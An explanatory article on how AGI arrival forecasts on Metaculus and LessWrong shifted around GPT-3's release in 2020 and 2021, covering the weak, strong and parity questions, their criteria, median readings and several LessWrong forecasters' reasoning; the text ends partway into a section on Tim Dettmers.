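# How AGI forecasts on Metaculus and LessWrong moved in 2020 and 2021

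## What AGI forecasts were being made in 2020, and what did they ask?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with roughly human-level ability across most cognitive tasks. People have tried to forecast its arrival for about as long as the field of AI has existed. In 2020, around the time OpenAI released the language model GPT-3, the expected date became earlier on the forecasting site Metaculus and among some writers on the forum LessWrong. Much of the movement on Metaculus reversed during 2021. Forecasters used quite different definitions of AGI, so the meaning of each shift depends on the definition behind it.

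Metaculus opened to the public in 2015. Its users assign probabilities to future events, stake no money, and are scored once the outcome is known. Transpolitica's *Measuring AGI* quotes Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and one of the founders, explaining the idea with the example of the United States entering a nuclear war. He argued that nobody can guess that probability well in one go, but many people together can break the routes to war into smaller questions and estimate the probability of each. A site can then find out who is good at this and combine their estimates. The result would be a rough map of possible futures, and in his words "a flawed map is much better than no map". For each question, Metaculus publishes a combined forecast called the community prediction, which gives recent forecasts more weight than old ones.

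LessWrong is a discussion forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Its original subject was human reasoning, and AI has long been one of its main topics. Members mostly write posts and comments, so they forecast AGI dates in whatever terms they prefer. In 2020 some members also drew their forecasts as curves using Elicit, a tool from the research group Ought.

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in a paper in late May 2020, is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It had 175 billion parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts), against 1.5 billion for its predecessor GPT-2, and it could attempt many tasks from a few examples in its input, with no further training. On 11 June OpenAI (2020) announced an API, an interface through which outside developers could send the model text and get a continuation back, but opened it only as a private beta. Most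 people first encountered GPT-3 in July. In the middle of that month OpenAI began to admit more applicants, according to the MIT Technology Review article *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good*, and social media filled with the results, which included short stories, songs, guitar tabs and web-page layouts made from a plain description. Dale (2020), in *GPT-3*, collected a sample of eight headlines, one from 1 June and the other seven from between 20 July and 26 August. "The release of GPT-3" can therefore refer to the paper, the API announcement or the wider access in July, which span about seven weeks. A forecast from mid-June came after the paper but before most people had seen the model at work.

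### Reading a timeline

An AGI timeline is a probability distribution over the arrival date. Naming a single year instead leaves out most of what a forecaster believes. Forecasters usually summarise the distribution with three dates. The forecast gives a 25% chance of arrival by the lower quartile, 50% by the median and 75% by the upper quartile.

On 8 February 2021, the community prediction on the weak AGI question, the first of the three Metaculus questions described below, had a median of 2036 and a middle half running from 2029 to 2059, according to Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021). This means that Metaculus users as a group gave a 25% chance of arrival before 2029, 50% before 2036 and 75% before 2059. The remaining 25% covers everything later, including never. About 10% of the probability fell within the next few years, and another 10% fell more than a century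 away.

In this example, the most likely years come before the median. A quarter of the probability falls in the seven years between 2029 and 2036, at more than three percentage points a year, while the next quarter is spread over 23 years, at about one point a year.

Because of that lopsidedness, a modest change of opinion can move the median by several years, and a shift towards later dates moves it more than an equal shift towards earlier ones. Suppose the probability is spread evenly within each interval between those dates. If forecasters then move five percentage points from before 2029 to after 2059, the median becomes about four and a half years later. If they instead move five points from after 2059 to before 2029, it becomes less than a year and a half earlier.

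### The weak AGI question

Metaculus opened question 3479 on 18 January 2020, more than four months before the GPT-3 paper. The background text, preserved in *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), began with the disagreement among experts. In one survey, half of the AI researchers gave a 50% chance of "high level machine intelligence" by 2040, while a fifth put the 50% point at 2100 or later. The question's author hoped Metaculus users could narrow this range. They needed an outcome that outsiders could check, so he picked four tests that he considered easy for a typical college-educated person.

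One of the four criteria was a Turing test, in which judges converse with a hidden machine and a hidden human and try to tell which is which. It had to be of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, which was awarded in a chatbot contest. The LessWrong post *On the Loebner Silver Prize a Turing test* describes the format of the contest's finals, which had four judges, four bots, four humans and four rounds. In each round a judge had 25 minutes to question one bot and one human by instant message, and a bot that fooled half the judges won silver. The contest last ran in that form in 2018 and ended after a 2019 edition without judges. The prize therefore no longer existed when Metaculus opened its question, and somebody would eventually have to decide what counted as the same type of test. The post makes a good case that this was the hardest of the four criteria, because it is the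 only one with an opponent, a judge who can keep pressing on a weak point after finding it.

The system also had to score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge. Winograd schemas are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that a reader resolves by common sense. In "the trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too large", "it" refers to the trophy, but replacing "large" with "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. Metaculus named the Winogrande dataset as one acceptable version.

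The system also had to reach the 75th percentile of that year's human students on the full mathematics section of an SAT, the American college-admission exam. In 2016, that meant a score of 600. The system had to work from images of the exam pages, and its training data had to include fewer than ten SAT exams but could include other collections of mathematics problems.

The last test was the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, which had long been difficult for learning programs because a player must make many correct moves before any reward appears. The system had to learn the game from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms, with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play.

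A further clause tied the four together. They had to be the work of a "single unified software system", integrated enough that it could, for instance, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report on its progress during the game. The clause was there to exclude a bundle of four specialist programs behind one interface. It also makes the question harder than a glance at the four tests would suggest, and harder to judge, since "unified" is a matter of degree. (GPT-3, which took in and put out only text, had a more obvious bearing on the language tests than on the game.)

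Metaculus would settle the question by a direct demonstration or a credible statement from the developers. If people disagreed, the question's author and two AI experts would vote. The date that counts is when the system is first publicly described, so a laboratory that kept such a system secret for two years would delay the date by two years.

People who quoted "the Metaculus AGI date" around 2020 often meant this question about "weakly" general AI. In February 2021 Astral Codex Ten still described it as a question about the "first AGI", though it noted that this was an easier problem than full human-level intelligence. A commenter under *6 year decrease of Metaculus AGI prediction*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warned that a system could do all four tasks and still fall well short of automating all human work, and the warning applies to the earlier figures too.

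### The strong AGI question

Metaculus opened a harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly* (2020), on 23 August 2020, some five weeks after the July demonstrations. The prediction market Manifold later copied the criteria into its own market, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly*. The criteria again describe a single unified system, but it must complete tasks that "at least some humans" can complete, whereas the weak question used tasks that a typical graduate could do easily.

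The Turing test in this version lasts two hours, and participants can send images and audio files as well as text. It is adversarial, meaning the judges ask interesting and difficult questions designed to favour the human participants and expose the machine. The system must also have general robotic capabilities, shown by assembling a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent, on its own when given suitable hardware and instructions written for people. It must average 90% across all the subjects in a question-and-answer dataset by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, which covers dozens of academic and professional fields, and score at least 75% in each. It must also solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS with its first answer to each, so it cannot generate many programs and submit the best one.

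The robot is the biggest change, because the weak question doesn't involve handling physical objects. A forecaster who expected rapid progress in language and slow progress in robotics could give an early date for the weak question and a late date for the other without contradicting themselves.

Forecasters cannot have read this text on the opening day, because Hendrycks and colleagues published the question-and-answer dataset in September 2020 and APPS in 2021, and the text refers to a "circa-2021" version of the car kit. Metaculus must have revised the criteria after forecasting began, so it is unclear exactly which criteria the first forecasters on the strong question saw. The criteria later changed again. The wording that Transpolitica copied in June 2022 matches Manifold's, but a copy from March 2026, in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, omits the 75% minimum for each subject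 and keeps only the 90% average. Matthew Barnett, who wrote the question, came to regard its criteria as out of date. In a comment on the post *Barnettian AGI*, he offered a replacement that drops the robot and the benchmarks and relies only on a long Turing test, in which the judges and human participants all have expert knowledge of how AI systems fail.

### The parity question

Anthony (2016) asked the oldest of the three questions, *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?*, on 1 December 2016. It concerns whether a machine would match human experts in an examination. Manifold's *Human-machine intelligence parity achieved before 2030* quotes it at length and uses the same set-up with an earlier deadline. Three expert interviewers spend two hours putting the same series of questions to one machine and three humans, by text, image, speech or other electronic means. The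 humans are graduate students from top-25 research universities, one each in physics, mathematics and computer science. The interviewers have no say in choosing them, but design the questions to favour them. Everyone may use the internet but may not consult another person. A disinterested third party then scores the answers blind.

In the quoted set-up, someone marks the answers as one would mark an exam. A machine could do well even if its speed or prose style made it obvious that it was a machine, and it could do badly on the physics even if it passed for a person in conversation. Astral Codex Ten was therefore not quite right to summarise this as "basically a Turing Test", with interviewers who communicate by text and try to work out which party is the machine.

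The questions also differ in that users give a distribution over dates on the weak and strong questions, but only the probability of a yes before 2040 on the parity question. That probability doesn't give a median date. If the community prediction is 60%, the implied median is before 2040, but it could be 2028 or 2039.

The three questions also do not form a strict order of difficulty. A system could beat the graduate students without being able to learn an Atari game in 100 hours, and a system that met all four weak criteria might do badly at graduate physics. The strong criteria do not include all the weak ones, since they have no video game test, although most forecasters evidently thought the strong criteria were much harder to meet.

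### Looser definitions, and why the dates do not join up

On LessWrong the question was vaguer, partly by design. In the late summer of 2020, members posted their forecasts in a thread on the "timeline until human-level AGI", with no agreed criteria. One of the organisers later wrote, in *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread*, that the vagueness had worked surprisingly well, because people used the interpretation they preferred and the disagreements about meaning came into the open. The interpretations differed considerably. Tim Dettmers, a deep learning researcher, required that an AGI make no "silly" mistakes, and his curve was very different from everyone else's. A user named datscilly used Metaculus criteria, including the Loebner test, and Rohin Shah forecast transformative AI instead. A commenter objected that the combined numbers meant little when "AGI" could cover anything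 from a collection of systems that replaces most menial jobs, with a success rate just above half, to a single system that does everything any human can do, at least as well and at no marginal cost. The organiser had already conceded much of this and offered the aggregate mostly as a curiosity.

Shah's target was transformative AI, meaning AI whose economic or social effect is comparable to that of the industrial revolution, whether or not any one system is general. In a report on AGI timing, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy used an intermediate definition of computer "program(s)" that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than a human would cost. This definition includes a collection of separate programs, which the Metaculus clause on unified systems excludes. It also limits cost, whereas a single very expensive demonstration would meet the criteria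 of the weak or strong question.

These differences in definition can shift a forecast by decades. Commenters under the *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread* pointed to another Metaculus question, on when transformative economic growth would occur. They reported that its median was 2093 and then, within a week, 2189. That question was about growth rather than AI, and a median that moves by almost a century in a week is not a reliable date. Still, Metaculus's median for weak AGI was 2036 in February 2021, so its users evidently saw passing four tests and transforming the world economy as separate events. Definitions can also make people disagree about AGI when they agree about the facts. *Barnettian AGI* describes some people who hold that AGI will never exist, whatever machines learn to do, and others who thought it had arrived with Gato, a system that DeepMind presented in 2022.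 People in the two groups might expect the same developments over the next few years.

Combining AGI dates from different questions can produce a misleading trend. In February 2021 the median on the weak question was 2036. By June 2022 it was October 2028, at least seven years earlier on unchanged criteria. The community prediction on the strong question that June was April 2038, as Transpolitica recorded. Comparing that date with the weak question's 2036 median would wrongly suggest that forecasters had come to expect AGI slightly later. The two questions also had different groups of forecasters, with 497 people having forecast on the weak question by then and 239 on the strong one.

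Of the three questions, only the weak one was already collecting dates when the GPT-3 paper came out. The strong question opened after the July 2020 demonstrations, so it has no forecasts from before them for comparison. The parity question had been running since 2016, but it produces a probability rather than a date.

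## How far and how fast did the Metaculus forecasts move?

On the weak AGI question, the median date fell from about 2050 in early 2020 to 2032 in August 2020, then rose to 2047 by October 2021. This account relies on five dated readings, only one of which was recorded at the time. The other four come from people who looked back at the question's history in 2022 or 2023. There is even less evidence for the strong AGI question and the parity question.

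### The weak AGI question, reading by reading

The earliest reading comes from *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, a 2023 news article in The Decoder. It puts the median at 2050 in early 2020, when Metaculus had just opened the question and only about 20 people had made a forecast. A separate German description of the article's chart gives the starting point as "circa 2050", so the true value may differ by a year or two. By October 2025, the same question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (Anthony, 2020), had about 1,700 forecasters.

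Three more readings come from comments of 12 April 2022 under *6 year decrease of Metaculus AGI prediction*, which presented the median's recent drop to 2036 as a massive update. Two commenters pointed out that the median had been even earlier in the past. Greg_Colbourn wrote that it reached its low of 2032 in August 2020 and then rose as high as 2047 by October 2021. AllAmericanBreakfast gave 2032 for November 2020. Both were presumably reading the same Metaculus chart, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation, but it does suggest that the median was at or near its low in both months.

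Astral Codex Ten published the remaining reading, a median of 2036, on 8 February 2021. It is the best of the five because the author recorded it on a known day and included the quartiles.

| Date of forecast | Median | Years away | Forecasters | Where the reading appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | 30 | about 20 | The Decoder, 2023 |
| August 2020 | 2032 | 12 | unknown | *6 year decrease of Metaculus AGI prediction*, April 2022 |
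| November 2020 | 2032 | 12 | unknown | *6 year decrease of Metaculus AGI prediction*, April 2022 |
| 8 February 2021 | 2036 | 15 | unknown | Astral Codex Ten, same day |
| October 2021 | 2047 | 26 | unknown | *6 year decrease of Metaculus AGI prediction*, April 2022 |

The forecaster counts for the medians between August 2020 and October 2021 are missing, but a later count suggests an upper limit. Another commenter, basil.halperin, noted in April 2022 that the number of forecasters had risen from 284 to 354 within a month. If the count never falls, the earlier medians came from more than 20 people and fewer than 285. These counts don't show how far new forecasters moved the median.

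Two sources allow a rough check of the high value of 2047. The April 2022 post described 2036 as six years earlier than previous estimates, which implies a median of about 2042 shortly before. The Decoder gives October 2042 as the median "about a year ago", meaning some time in the first half of 2022. Both place the median in the early 2040s a few months after October 2021, which is at least compatible with a peak of 2047 followed by a modest decline.

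The median date for weak AGI moved 18 years earlier in 2020 and then 15 years later by October 2021, which reversed five-sixths of the fall. Because a fixed date gets closer as time passes, the change can also be measured in years remaining. By that measure, the forecast fell from 30 years to 12 and then rose to 26, regaining 14 of the 18 years. By either measure, users in October 2021 still expected weak AGI somewhat sooner than the first 20 forecasters had.

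### When the fall happened

There is no known published reading of the median between early 2020 and August 2020. The GPT-3 paper in late May, the API announcement in June and the wider access in July all fall in that gap. The known readings are too far apart to date the fall in the median even to the month.

The speed of the move is similarly uncertain. The question opened on 18 January, so the median took at most seven and a half months to move 18 years, an average of at least 2.4 years per month. If the whole move came after the GPT-3 paper, it took at most about three months, an average of at least about six years per month. If it came only after the July demonstrations, it took around six weeks.

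Most of the fall in the median could also have happened in February or March, as the first few dozen users arrived and before anyone saw GPT-3. The five readings show that the forecast was much earlier after GPT-3 than in the question's first weeks, but they don't show when it moved, so people who describe a drop "at" GPT-3 are assuming the timing.

Metaculus keeps a history for each question, and in 2023 a LessWrong user downloaded and plotted the one for the strong AGI question. Plotting the weak question's history for the spring and summer of 2020 would show whether the fall was sudden or gradual.

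The rise is easier to describe than the fall because the February reading was taken partway through it. The median rose by four years in the roughly three months between November 2020 and 8 February 2021, then by another 11 years in about eight months. Both periods average a little over one year per month, which looks like a steady drift, although three readings can't rule out jumps in between. On these averages, the fall was nearly twice as fast as the rise, and possibly much faster.

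### What the movements meant in probability

A change of 11 or 18 years sounds enormous. The community's actual change of opinion was smaller, because the distribution was so wide.

From February to October 2021, the median Metaculus forecast for weak AGI moved 11 years later, from 2036 to 2047. In February, users also gave a 75% chance of weak AGI before 2059. If the probability between 2036 and 2059 is spread evenly, they gave about a 62% chance of weak AGI before 2047. By October that chance had fallen to 50%, which is too small a change to mean that users had abandoned their earlier view.

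The same conversion for the 2020 fall requires a guess, since nobody recorded the quartiles for August 2020. In early 2020 the median was 2050, so the chance of weak AGI before then was 50%. If the August distribution had the same shape as the one in February 2021 but lay four years earlier, its upper quartile was 2055 and the chance of weak AGI before 2050 was about 70%. If instead the time remaining until the median and the upper quartile was shorter by the same proportion, the upper quartile was about 2050 and the chance was about 75%. So the chance of weak AGI before 2050 probably rose by 20 or 25 percentage points, which is a substantial change but much less dramatic than the 18-year fall in the median suggests.

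### The strong AGI question

Metaculus opened the strong AGI question on 23 August 2020, by which time the weak median was already at or near its lowest point.

The best evidence of how the strong median moved is the 2023 plot in the comments on Chris Leong's *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023). The commenter who posted it fitted a straight line to the whole history and found that the expected date had moved 5.5 years earlier with each passing year. (The first fit gave 6.5, which changed when the commenter downloaded the data again.) Taken alone, that slope would suggest that the forecast had moved earlier at a steady rate since 2020.

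Another commenter looked at the points instead of the line and saw an inverted V, with the expected date drifting later through all of 2021 and then dropping steeply in 2022 and 2023. This person put the turn at around December 2021 but couldn't recall any event from that month that would explain it. A third commenter doubted that the data could support so exact a date, since some forecasts from early 2022 were even later than those from late 2021. This commenter thought the median had risen slowly until a single steep drop in early 2022. Both agreed that the strong median moved later during 2021, as the weak median did.

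It is much harder to say how far the strong question's median moved. The closest available figure comes from a 2023 article in The Decoder, which gives the median about a year earlier as mid-2057. That was in 2022, after the period of the drift. The weak question's median was October 2042 at roughly the same time, nearly 15 years earlier than the strong one. The strong median may well have been similar at the end of 2021, but the noise that the third commenter complained about makes it unwise to name a specific year.

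### The parity question

Anthony's parity question opened in December 2016 and so covers the whole period, but the written accounts don't include its percentage for 2020 or 2021. The only value that can be dated is 96%, from about 2,800 forecasters, in November 2025.

Astral Codex Ten discussed the question in February 2021 and called the forecast "much bolder" than a 2036 median for weak AGI, but didn't give the percentage in the text. The post later described forecasters as expecting AGI between 2035 and 2040, which suggests they put the probability of parity before 2040 above 50%.

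The missing number would help explain why the weak AGI forecast moved to later dates in 2021. The February distribution implies a chance of about 54% that weak AGI would arrive before 2040. By October, the median was 2047, so that chance had fallen below 50%. If the parity percentage fell over the same months, the drift reflected a more general loss of confidence in rapid progress. If it didn't, the drift might have had more to do with the weak question's particular tests, such as Montezuma's Revenge, or with the people who happened to be answering it.

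### A test of suddenness

By February 2021, Metaculus also had a question about how the parity forecast itself would change. Tamay's *Will AI progress surprise us by predictions of AGI jumping sharply?* asked whether the odds of parity before 2040 would suddenly triple. Manifold's *Will AI progress surprise Metaculus?* preserves the full wording.

The motive was a dispute about whether AI would advance in many small steps or a few large ones. If progress is "lumpy", past trends are a poor guide, and a team that finds one large improvement might get far ahead of its competitors. Large jumps in progress are difficult to measure directly because people disagree about what to measure, so Tamay chose to measure surprise. If a large jump occurs, a crowd of attentive forecasters should abruptly change its published probability.

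The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1−p), so a probability of 60% means odds of 1.5 to 1. Tripling them gives 4.5 to 1, or 81.8%. For its odds to triple, a probability of p has to rise to 3p/(1+2p), which is 92.3% from 80% and 96.4% from 90%. Odds are a better measure than percentage points here because a forecast that is already high has little room to rise. The forecast was 96% in November 2025, and an increase to 98.6% would triple its odds.

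The test is fairly strict. The odds must at least triple within two months, both in the community prediction and in the "Metaculus prediction", a separate aggregate that the site calculated. (Astral Codex Ten gave the period as one month, which makes the test sound harder than it is.) A gradual rise doesn't count, however large. If the odds rose by 70% every two months, they would never meet the condition, yet after a year they would be 24 times as high, and a forecast of 60% would have become 97%. The test also counts only increases, so no loss of confidence in 2021, however abrupt, could have triggered it.

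In December 2024 Metaculus still showed a live forecast of 80% for the question, from 526 forecasters, with a middle range of 69% to 90%, so evidently nobody had resolved it as a yes. This is some evidence that the parity forecast did not jump in 2021, but only if somebody was watching for a jump. The evidence doesn't cover the summer of 2020 unless the question was already open by then.

The weak question allows a rough version of the same test for 2020. Tripling the odds from 50% gives 75%, so the forecast passes if the chance of weak AGI before 2050 reached 75% in August. The two guesses above about the shape of the August distribution put that chance at either 70%, which fails, or about 75%, which just passes. So the forecast moved by close to the amount that Tamay later chose as the threshold for a surprise. Because of the gap in the readings, they don't show whether the move took two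 months or seven.

By contrast, the forecast on a 2016 Metaculus question about whether a Go program would beat a professional player changed suddenly. According to Astral Codex Ten, it stood at 30% before DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the professional Fan Hui and at 90% afterwards, with the remaining 10% reflecting an argument over whether the match was official enough to count. The odds rose 21-fold, and the cause was clear. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because the match very nearly settled the question, whereas GPT-3 met none of the four weak AGI criteria in full. But it shows that a confident claim of a jump requires a forecast from shortly before the event and another from shortly after.

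### ARK Invest's 80 years

The most striking version of the 2020 shift appears in *Big Ideas 2024* (2024), by the investment firm ARK Invest. It charts the expected number of years until the launch of a general AI system, using Metaculus data up to 3 January 2024. The average is 80 years before GPT-3 and falls to 50 with OpenAI's announcement of GPT-3. The later labels on the chart are 34, 18 and 8.

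The chart's notes list the criteria as a two-hour adversarial Turing test, a question-and-answer benchmark and the assembly of a model car. These are the criteria of the strong AGI question, which opened after GPT-3's release, so no Metaculus user could have forecast 80 years on it before then.

According to the small print, ARK's green lines are "derived estimates" for strongly formulated AI, calculated from forecasts for a weaker benchmark. That benchmark is almost certainly the weak AGI question, the only one of the three that was collecting dates before GPT-3. The lines therefore show ARK's estimate of what forecasters might have thought about a harder question.

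The notes don't give the conversion, but the reconstructed series narrows it down. ARK can't have added a fixed number of years to every weak forecast, because its figure falls by 30 years at GPT-3, while the weak median lost only 18 years in its whole descent. A fixed multiple is more plausible. The weak median was about 30 years away in early 2020, so ARK's 80 years is around 2.7 times as long. Dividing ARK's 50 years by 2.7 gives a weak median about 19 years away, or roughly 2039, which would be partway through the fall. Using that value to fill the empty months of 2020 would rely on a guess about ARK's arithmetic. The 50 may instead come from the strong question's first weeks, in which case the chart compares a converted forecast with a real one.

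In either case the baseline is unreliable. Metaculus opened the weak AGI question only four months before the GPT-3 paper, so a "pre GPT-3 average" can cover at most four months, beginning with those 20 forecasters. Multiplying their answers by 2.7 does not make them more reliable. The chart correctly shows that forecasts became earlier in 2020, but the fall from 80 to 50 is a poor measure of GPT-3's effect on expectations of strong AGI.

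The later labels seem more reliable. In the first half of 2022, The Decoder's date of mid-2057 was about 35 years away, close to ARK's figure of 34 years, so by then the chart was probably following the strong question itself.

### "50 years away as recently as 2020"

*Shrinking AGI timelines*, an article by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says the median Metaculus forecast for AGI was "50 years away as recently as 2020" and has fallen dramatically since. The article criticises the question's definition of AGI for including robotics, so it must mean the strong question.

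The statement that AGI was "50 years away in 2020" would be wrong for the weak question at every recorded date that year, when the median fell from 30 years away to 12. It could be true for the strong question, but only in the last four months of the year. If the figure is a genuine median from the strong question, the forecasters had been able to read about GPT-3 for weeks and still thought that a machine able to pass the long Turing test and build the model car was 50 years away. A reader who sees only the figure is likely to assume that the forecast was made before GPT-3.

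The fifty-year figure from late 2020 implies a date of about 2070, while The Decoder's figure for the first half of 2022 is mid-2057. If the median moved later throughout 2021, there are two possible explanations for the gap. The median may have dropped by well over a decade in the last months of 2020, soon after the question opened, and then risen part of the way back. Or it may have been beyond 2070 at the end of 2021 and dropped sharply in early 2022. The first seems more likely, since new questions with few forecasters often move a long way at the start, but these dates alone don't show which happened.

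ARK's chart also shows 50 years, but both figures come from Metaculus data, so they are not independent measurements.

The article also refers to a median in its text but a "mean estimate" in the caption to its graph, which describes a fall from 50 years to five in four years. The mean and median are far apart in distributions as lopsided as these. On the weak question in February 2021, the median was 15 years away, but about 10% of the probability lay more than a century ahead, and that tail alone adds at least ten years to the mean. Spreading the rest evenly within its intervals gives a mean of 30 years or more, at least double the median. A 50-year mean would therefore be a much less sceptical forecast than a 50-year median. The five-year figure also doesn't match the medians in the text. An earlier version from 80,000 Hours gives a median of 2031 as of December 2024, six to seven years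 ahead, and the current version gives 2033 as of February 2026.

Summaries that skip from 2020 to 2023 or 2024 also leave out the swing in between. The Decoder's series for weak AGI gives forecasts of 2050, October 2042 and January 2026. This suggests a slow decline followed by a fast one because it omits the median's fall to 2032 and subsequent rise to 2047 between the first two forecasts.

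## What did the public forecasting threads on LessWrong record in 2020?

In August 2020, when the Metaculus median for weak AGI was at its low of 2032, some LessWrong members posted whole probability distributions under their usernames and explained how they arrived at them. The Metaculus readings include only medians, with no explanations.

The idea for a public forecasting thread grew out of a post in which the researcher Alex Irpan updated his AGI timeline. One reader noticed that Irpan's older forecast put 40% probability on a single five-year window, and another, who had plotted the figures in Elicit, replied that the plot made this much more obvious. One commenter guessed that a substantial fraction of people would revise their timelines if they saw them plotted. Ngo, Kokotajlo and Pace then invited everyone to plot their timelines in *Forecasting Thread*.

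### How the thread worked

Each participant divided the future into intervals, which Elicit called bins, and gave each one a probability. For example, someone who thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving before 2050 would leave the start date blank, enter 2050 as the end date and type 50%. The chart ran from January 2021 to January 2100, but participants could also put probability on earlier dates or on everything after 2100, which included "never". Anyone could overlay one person's curve on another's.

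The organisers combined 14 of these forecasts into one mixture distribution. *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread* gives its median as 20 June 2047 and its most likely date as 2 November 2033, though the exact days are artefacts of the software. The mixture gave about a 30% chance of AGI by 2036 and put about a fifth of its probability after 2100. The medians of the individual forecasts ranged from June 2030 to after 2100.

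A mixture averages the probabilities that individual forecasters gave for AGI by a given date. The organisers weighted the average by the votes each comment received, so the formula is F(t) = w₁F₁(t) + … + w₁₄F₁₄(t), where F₁(t) is the first forecaster's probability of AGI by date t and w₁ is that person's share of all the votes. If one forecaster gives 50% by 2036 and gets 10 votes, while another gives 10% and gets 30 votes, the weighted average is 20%, compared with a plain average of 30%.

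Readers vote for comments that they agree with or find interesting or well argued, and early comments have longer to collect votes. Votes don't measure forecasting skill, so the mixture is closer to a record of which forecasts readers liked. Metaculus's community prediction doesn't favour forecasters with good records either, but it doesn't favour popular ones.

The mixture's most likely date is more than 13 years before its median because narrow forecasts affect the curve's shape more than broad ones. A forecaster who puts 25% on a 13-year window adds almost two percentage points to each of those years, while one who spreads 60% over the rest of the century adds less than one point to any year. A few forecasts with sharp peaks around 2030 could therefore put the combined curve's peak there, even though the mixture gave AGI less than a one-in-three chance by 2036.

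The mixture's median was 15 years later than the weak AGI median on Metaculus that month. Most participants had something harder in mind than passing the four tests in the Metaculus question, so the gap doesn't show that LessWrong was more sceptical. Mati Roy, for instance, required an AI better at any task than any human alive in 2020. He gave a 1% chance that it already existed and a 52% chance that it never would. Samuel Dylan Martin required an agent that could plan towards a goal and carry the plan out. If a collection of AI services did most useful work instead, he would count that as AGI never having arrived.

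### Ethan Perez's forecast from existing methods

Ethan Perez, a machine learning researcher, gave the most explicit calculation. He took his definition of AGI from Metaculus and summarised it as a single model that can "see, talk, act, and reason". He then divided the possibilities into two cases, one in which researchers reach AGI by enlarging and combining existing methods, which he called prosaic AGI, and one in which they need fundamental breakthroughs.

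Perez expected the prosaic route to have three stages. Researchers would first build a language model with human-level command of language, which he thought would take between 1.5 and 4.5 years, with a median of 2.5. They could make models up to 1,000 times larger than GPT-3 before running into serious hardware problems, and could perhaps gain another factor of 100 with designs that use only part of the model at a time. They would then add vision, which he thought would take another two to six years, with a median of four. Many techniques for joining vision and language already existed, but he expected that the two parts would have to be trained together, which makes each experiment slow and expensive. Finally, the model would learn to act, for example by trading stocks or navigating web pages, which he estimated would take between zero and six years, with a median of two.

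The three medians add up to 8.5 years, or early 2029, which matches the median he stated for this route. The shortest times add up to 3.5 years and the longest to 16.5, which gives his range of 2024 to 2037. That range is probably wider than necessary, because the total reaches 2037 only if all three stages take as long as he thought plausible. That is much less likely than one stage taking that long, unless the same problem delays all three.

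He also gave each stage a chance of working at all, assuming that the earlier ones had worked. These were 3/4 for language, 2/3 for vision and 1/2 for action:

3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/4

Perez gave a 25% chance of AGI from existing methods, which is the product of three probabilities. That product is sensitive to small errors in the same direction. If each probability were ten percentage points higher, the product would be 39%, and if each were ten points lower, it would be 15%. Perez was surely not confident to within ten points about any of them.

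Perez assigned the remaining 75% to breakthroughs. He saw no good way to predict when these would come, so he put 15% after 2100 and spread the other 60% evenly over the years before, at about three-quarters of a point per year. Adding the 25% between 2024 and 2037 raised those years to about 2.7 points each. A commenter found the resulting peak "really suspicious". Perez replied that it was intentional. If existing methods could produce AGI, he expected them to do so within about 13 years, and after that researchers would probably have hit some limit.

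These numbers imply a median of about 2054, but the curve Perez posted had a median of 2046. Most or all of the difference probably comes from Elicit, which had smoothed his bins so that the later years sloped downwards, although he had wanted them flat. He noticed this only when one of Elicit's developers recomputed the distribution for him. The difference of about eight years is as large as many of the changes of mind that people reported in 2020.

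### datscilly's forecast from the age of the field

A user named datscilly ignored most of the technical detail and started from a rule of thumb that a thing has a 50% chance of lasting at least as long again as it already has. He dated the search for AGI from the Dartmouth summer conference of 1956. It was therefore 64 years old in 2020, and the rule gives a median of another 64 years, or 2084.

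The rule assumes only that the present is equally likely to fall anywhere between the start of the search and its end. If the search has lasted T years, the chance that it ends within the next t years is t/(T + t). When T is 64, the chance reaches 25% after 21.3 years, 50% after 64 and 75% after 192. The chance that the search lasts more than another 500 years is about 11%, close to the 10% datscilly had in mind for AGI not arriving in that time.

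He blended the estimate from the rule with a second one. If the machine learning methods of the time could be scaled up to AGI, he thought the middle half of the distribution might run from 2028 to 2045. He said this range was closer than his own forecast to what LessWrong and the Metaculus community were predicting. The comparison is loose, but it is one of the few remarks from August 2020 on how narrow the Metaculus distribution was, and it is consistent with the median of 2032.

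One commenter objected to counting in calendar years, because most AI researchers who have ever worked did so in the previous decade. If the field is halfway through the necessary *researcher-years*, AGI is much closer than 2084. The writer Gwern had already joked about this kind of reasoning. While the number of researchers grows exponentially, the total work doubles at regular intervals, so the forecast always puts AGI one doubling away. Another commenter doubted that any such rule could work, because researchers had also spent those 64 years failing to build a rat's brain, an emulated human and a vastly superhuman machine, and the field could not plausibly be halfway to all three.

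The rule also makes the coming year more likely than any later one. For 2020 it gives about a 7% chance of AGI within five years, which one participant thought far too high given the visible state of AI. That objection seems right, because the rule is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows only how old the field is, and participants on LessWrong knew much more. In the thread, the rule was mainly useful as a check on the other participants, several of whom had left little room for the possibility that their whole picture of AI progress was wrong. At least one participant took datscilly's curve, moved some probability out of the first few years and posted the result as his own forecast.

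### Tim Dettmers's argument from hardware

Tim Dettmers, who worked on running large language models efficiently, argued that AGI was physically impossible on classical computers. He had held this view for five years, and GPT-3 hadn't changed it.

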